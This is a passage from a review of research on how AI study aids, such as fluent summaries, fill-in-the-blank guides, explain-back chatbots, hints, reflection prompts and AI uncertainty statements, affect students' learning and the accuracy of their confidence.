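Test scores did not differ reliably between the groups, but the guide with blanks helped more than the plain guide on the two questions per text whose answers matched a blank.

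Confidence did differ. Students who reread the texts or used the plain guide became more overconfident, while those who filled in blanks stayed about as overconfident as before.

The plain guide, a fluent AI summary, did not reliably raise overconfidence more than rereading the original text did. After allowing for the students' first predictions, Klopukh estimates that they were overconfident by 14 points with the plain guide and 12 points with rereading, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

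The predictions for individual texts suggest that mistakes and unfinished blanks worked as a warning. Students left the most blanks empty and made the most mistakes in the guides on volcanoes and antibiotics. Their average predictions for those two texts fell by about two points, while predictions among students who reread the same texts rose by nine and seven points. But predictions also fell by a point for the text on intelligence tests, where students made the fewest mistakes. It is also unclear whether students reacted to not knowing the answers or to running out of time.

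The evidence on resolution is weaker. The table gives Kendall's tau, which resembles gamma but also counts tied pairs in its denominator, so it tends to be closer to zero. The students with blanks had the highest resolution after studying, but also after the first reading, before anyone had seen a guide. When Klopukh adjusted for this initial difference, the blanks still had some advantage over rereading. The data were about three times as likely if the blanks and the plain guide led to the same resolution than if they didn't.

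These students had the text and four possible answers in front of them, so they could fill in a blank by finding the matching sentence, without relying on memory. Blanks without the text or answer choices should give a clearer warning, because the later test will require recall or understanding without the text, but this experiment didn't try them.

### Explaining back, counterarguments and hints

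Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three alternatives in a system called Deep3. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four versions:

- The *standard* version gave a complete answer at once.
- The *explaining* version answered, asked users to explain the answer in their own words, and gave feedback.
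- The *contrast* version offered counterarguments and questions about common misconceptions.
- The *hints* version helped users with one step at a time. They could unlock the solution after making an attempt.

Participants used their version to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers.

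People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but earned an average grade of 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained the concept back rated their understanding at 4.32 and earned 2.36. The standard group averaged 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, and its grades were the lowest on both tasks. The next table shows how far each of the other groups was ahead of the standard group, in standard deviations.

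| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Contrast | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Hints | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Only the advantage of hints on the puzzle was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The other advantages may be real, but with about 21 people per group, they are too uncertain to rank.

Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining back brought people's confidence closest to their actual understanding. The averages fit this, but the difference in self-ratings was only a third of a point. A rating of 4.32 out of 5 is also not a prediction of a grade. The experiment changed more than the kind of help, since the standard chatbot gave long answers, while the other versions gave one or two paragraphs and could produce summaries and quizzes. The shorter answers may have been easier to learn from. Participants took no later test without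 AI.

According to the abstract, explaining back increased workload, but the full results show no reliable difference in workload between the four versions (p = 0.65). Average workload on the puzzle ranged from 2.90 to 3.02 across the groups and was lowest in the group with hints. If people learned more with hints, what they spent their effort on probably mattered more than how much work the task felt like overall.

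More explaining back had mixed results in calculus. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, had 92 people practice for an hour. After each correct answer, one group wrote an explanation, which an AI graded red, yellow or green. "Because it is what it is" earned a red. A second group chose the right explanation from three options, and a third went straight to the next problem.

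This experiment included problems that lacked information needed to solve them. The right response was "Not enough information", which resembles "I don't know" but refers to a gap in the problem rather than in the person's knowledge. People who had written explanations gave better reasons on these problems than people who had not, by about 12 percentage points. They also chose "Not enough information" more often when it was correct, but that difference could be due to chance.

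Writing explanations took time. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Chen's dissertation summary, covers the same experiment and reports that people who wrote explanations got through 17 practice problems on average, while those who explained nothing got through 59. Both groups' scores improved by about nine percentage points, so explaining neither raised nor lowered people's overall gains in the hour.

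Users also have to explain the answer back without looking at it. One Deep3 user reported having "scrolled a bit up to see the actual answer". Checking the answer can correct a mistake, but someone who checks before explaining may learn only whether they can rephrase it. Asking for the explanation after a break, with the chat hidden, would be closer to the delayed summaries that improved readers' judgments.

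### When hints hide the gap

Hints leave some of the work to the learner, but she can still come away overconfident, as the Turkish students with GPT Tutor did. This is a particular risk if hints become more specific each time she fails, because the final hint may nearly contain the answer and she still finishes the problem feeling successful. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) points out that research has rarely looked at how a tutor's help changes while a student remains stuck. A tool could follow the problem with a similar exercise without hints. If she can't solve it, she learns that she relied on the hints more than she thought.

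Students who use AI for guidance may do better on unaided work. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of a statistics course, students who used a language model in a guided way did no better during practice. But on one quiz they took without help, they scored 23 points higher than students who had not used a model and 16 points higher than those who had used one without restrictions. The second difference could be due to chance. The researchers also grouped students by how they behaved, so the guided group may have contained the more conscientious ones.

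The evidence that well-designed AI can support learning in general is stronger. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The tools improved results on supervised, in-person exams. This shows that AI help doesn't have to reduce unaided performance, but exam results alone don't show whether students knew which topics they had mastered. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of AI tutors and finds that the benefits depend on how the teaching is structured and how engaged students are. It finds much less evidence about what students retain later.

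### Prompts to reflect and feedback on predictions

A tool can also ask people to think about what they know. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), 40 university students searched for information with an AI tool. Some prompts encouraged them to pause, assess their understanding and consider other perspectives. The prompts led students to ask more follow-up questions and explore more topics.

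Asking more questions is a sign of control, since students acted on something they had noticed or been asked to consider, but it doesn't show that their monitoring became more accurate. A prompt such as "Do you understand this?" gives the vaccine student no new evidence about her understanding. If the explanation felt clear, she can answer "yes" and carry on. "Explain what happens after the body makes antibodies" is a better prompt because she has to attempt an explanation, which can reveal what she doesn't understand.

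Feedback on predictions would give a student evidence of how accurately she judges her own learning. She might predict a score of 80 percent, get 50 without AI, and then see the two figures side by side. Microsoft's review of research on AI in classrooms recommends helping students calibrate their sense of progress, partly because they often overestimate what they have learned with AI.

But a single overall score may correct only her average confidence. A first test corrected the students' average confidence, but they still expected to remember large print better. To help her decide whether to review antibodies or memory cells, the tool would have to show her which answers she was sure of but got wrong.

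The test must also match what the learner will need to do later. If she predicts her score on a set of exercises and then does them with a chatbot, accurate feedback will teach her to predict her performance with help.

### Statements of uncertainty from the AI

An AI system could warn people directly by stating that it is unsure of an answer. This would be most useful where people only have to decide whether to accept the answer, as in the experiments on film questions. The warning works only if the system's answers are less accurate when it expresses doubt than when it does not.

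In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It expresses doubt about 25 of its answers, 15 of which are wrong.

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a statement of doubt | 75 | 70 | 93% |
| With a statement of doubt | 25 | 10 | 40% |

If people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, they would earn an average of 6 cents per question by accepting every AI answer, and 6.5 cents by answering "I don't know" whenever the AI expressed doubt. If the AI instead attached the same caution to all 100 answers, every answer would have an 80 percent chance of being right. The caution would be true but, like pale print on every line, would not show people which answers to doubt.

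Even an accurate statement of doubt is about the answer, not the reader's understanding. An AI may be rightly confident in its explanation of how vaccines work while the student has understood none of it. An AI's doubts might also make someone doubt things she knows well, since Li and colleagues found that an AI's expressed confidence can influence people's confidence in their own judgments.

### Effort that does not help

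Designers cannot restore the warning just by adding a delay or an awkward font, because these are the same whether or not a person knows the answer. Hard-to-read fonts did not improve reasoning, and the statistics students who had to wait for AI did not learn reliably more than those who had it from the start. In the calculus experiment, people who chose an explanation from a menu also had an extra step after every problem, but their explanations on the unsolvable problems were no better than those of people who had explained nothing.

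Menus can be useful, since the blanks in Klopukh's study guides also had menus and affected confidence. The calculus experiment, however, measured the quality of explanations. Choosing from a menu could help people notice a gap in their understanding without doing much to fill it.

Learners may also avoid useful effort. In Klopukh's experiment, 76 percent of students said they had enjoyed studying with the plain guide, compared with 56 percent for the guide with blanks and 22 percent for rereading. But students did not clearly reject the blanks. About 60 percent would choose that guide for their own work, compared with 67 percent for the plain one, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

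People can keep using a tool but skip its demanding steps. Users of Deep3's contrast version saw about 2.5 questions per task and answered 0.8. Some users of the explaining version didn't realize they were supposed to reply to the request for an explanation. In the seven-week statistics study, the researchers rated students' conversations with the AI and found less effort among those who could ask it anything than among those it quizzed.

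Outside an experiment, a student who finds a tutor's questions annoying can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Eleftheriou and colleagues expect that many students who liked Deep3 would not give up the tools they already use, and suggest building its features into those tools. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* describes a survey of science and engineering students in which 54 percent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers. Students in the second group may just leave if a tutor refuses to give them the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) also notes that students often seek help by just asking for answers.

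One compromise is to require effort only occasionally. A tool could explain a topic in full, then ask the student to explain it from memory at the end of the session. This would take a few minutes and could still show her that she is missing a step. Experiments in which people are free to stop using the tool could test how much checking they will tolerate and how little is enough to keep their judgments accurate.

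### When to remove the difficulty

Some difficulty has nothing to do with what a person is trying to learn. Even an immunologist would struggle with a badly written chapter on vaccines, or with a good one in a language she barely reads, and her difficulty wouldn't be a sign of gaps in her knowledge of immunity. If someone who already understands the subject would find the page just as hard, AI can usually make it easier without hiding a useful warning.

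According to Microsoft's review, university students with disabilities reported that generative AI made learning materials more accessible and helped them find resources independently. A student with dyslexia who listens to the vaccine chapter still has to follow the argument, so she can still notice where she stops understanding it.

Methods meant to restore the warning can also give a false one when a student struggles with the language rather than the subject. A student who has to explain vaccines in English, her second language, may get a poor grade from an AI because of her English and conclude that she doesn't understand the biology. She should be able to answer in her first language, or aloud. Eleftheriou and colleagues similarly gave participants with weaker English more time for the tasks.

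Deciding how much a simplified text should leave out is harder. An AI can split a tangled sentence about memory cells into shorter ones without changing what the student has to understand. If it leaves out memory cells to shorten the page, the page will be easier to read, but she will have no chance to notice that she can't explain why a vaccine's protection lasts. The same problem arises with translation when the language is part of the lesson. A biology student can translate a German paper on vaccines without losing anything she needs, but a student of German would lose the practice and wouldn't see which words she doesn't know.
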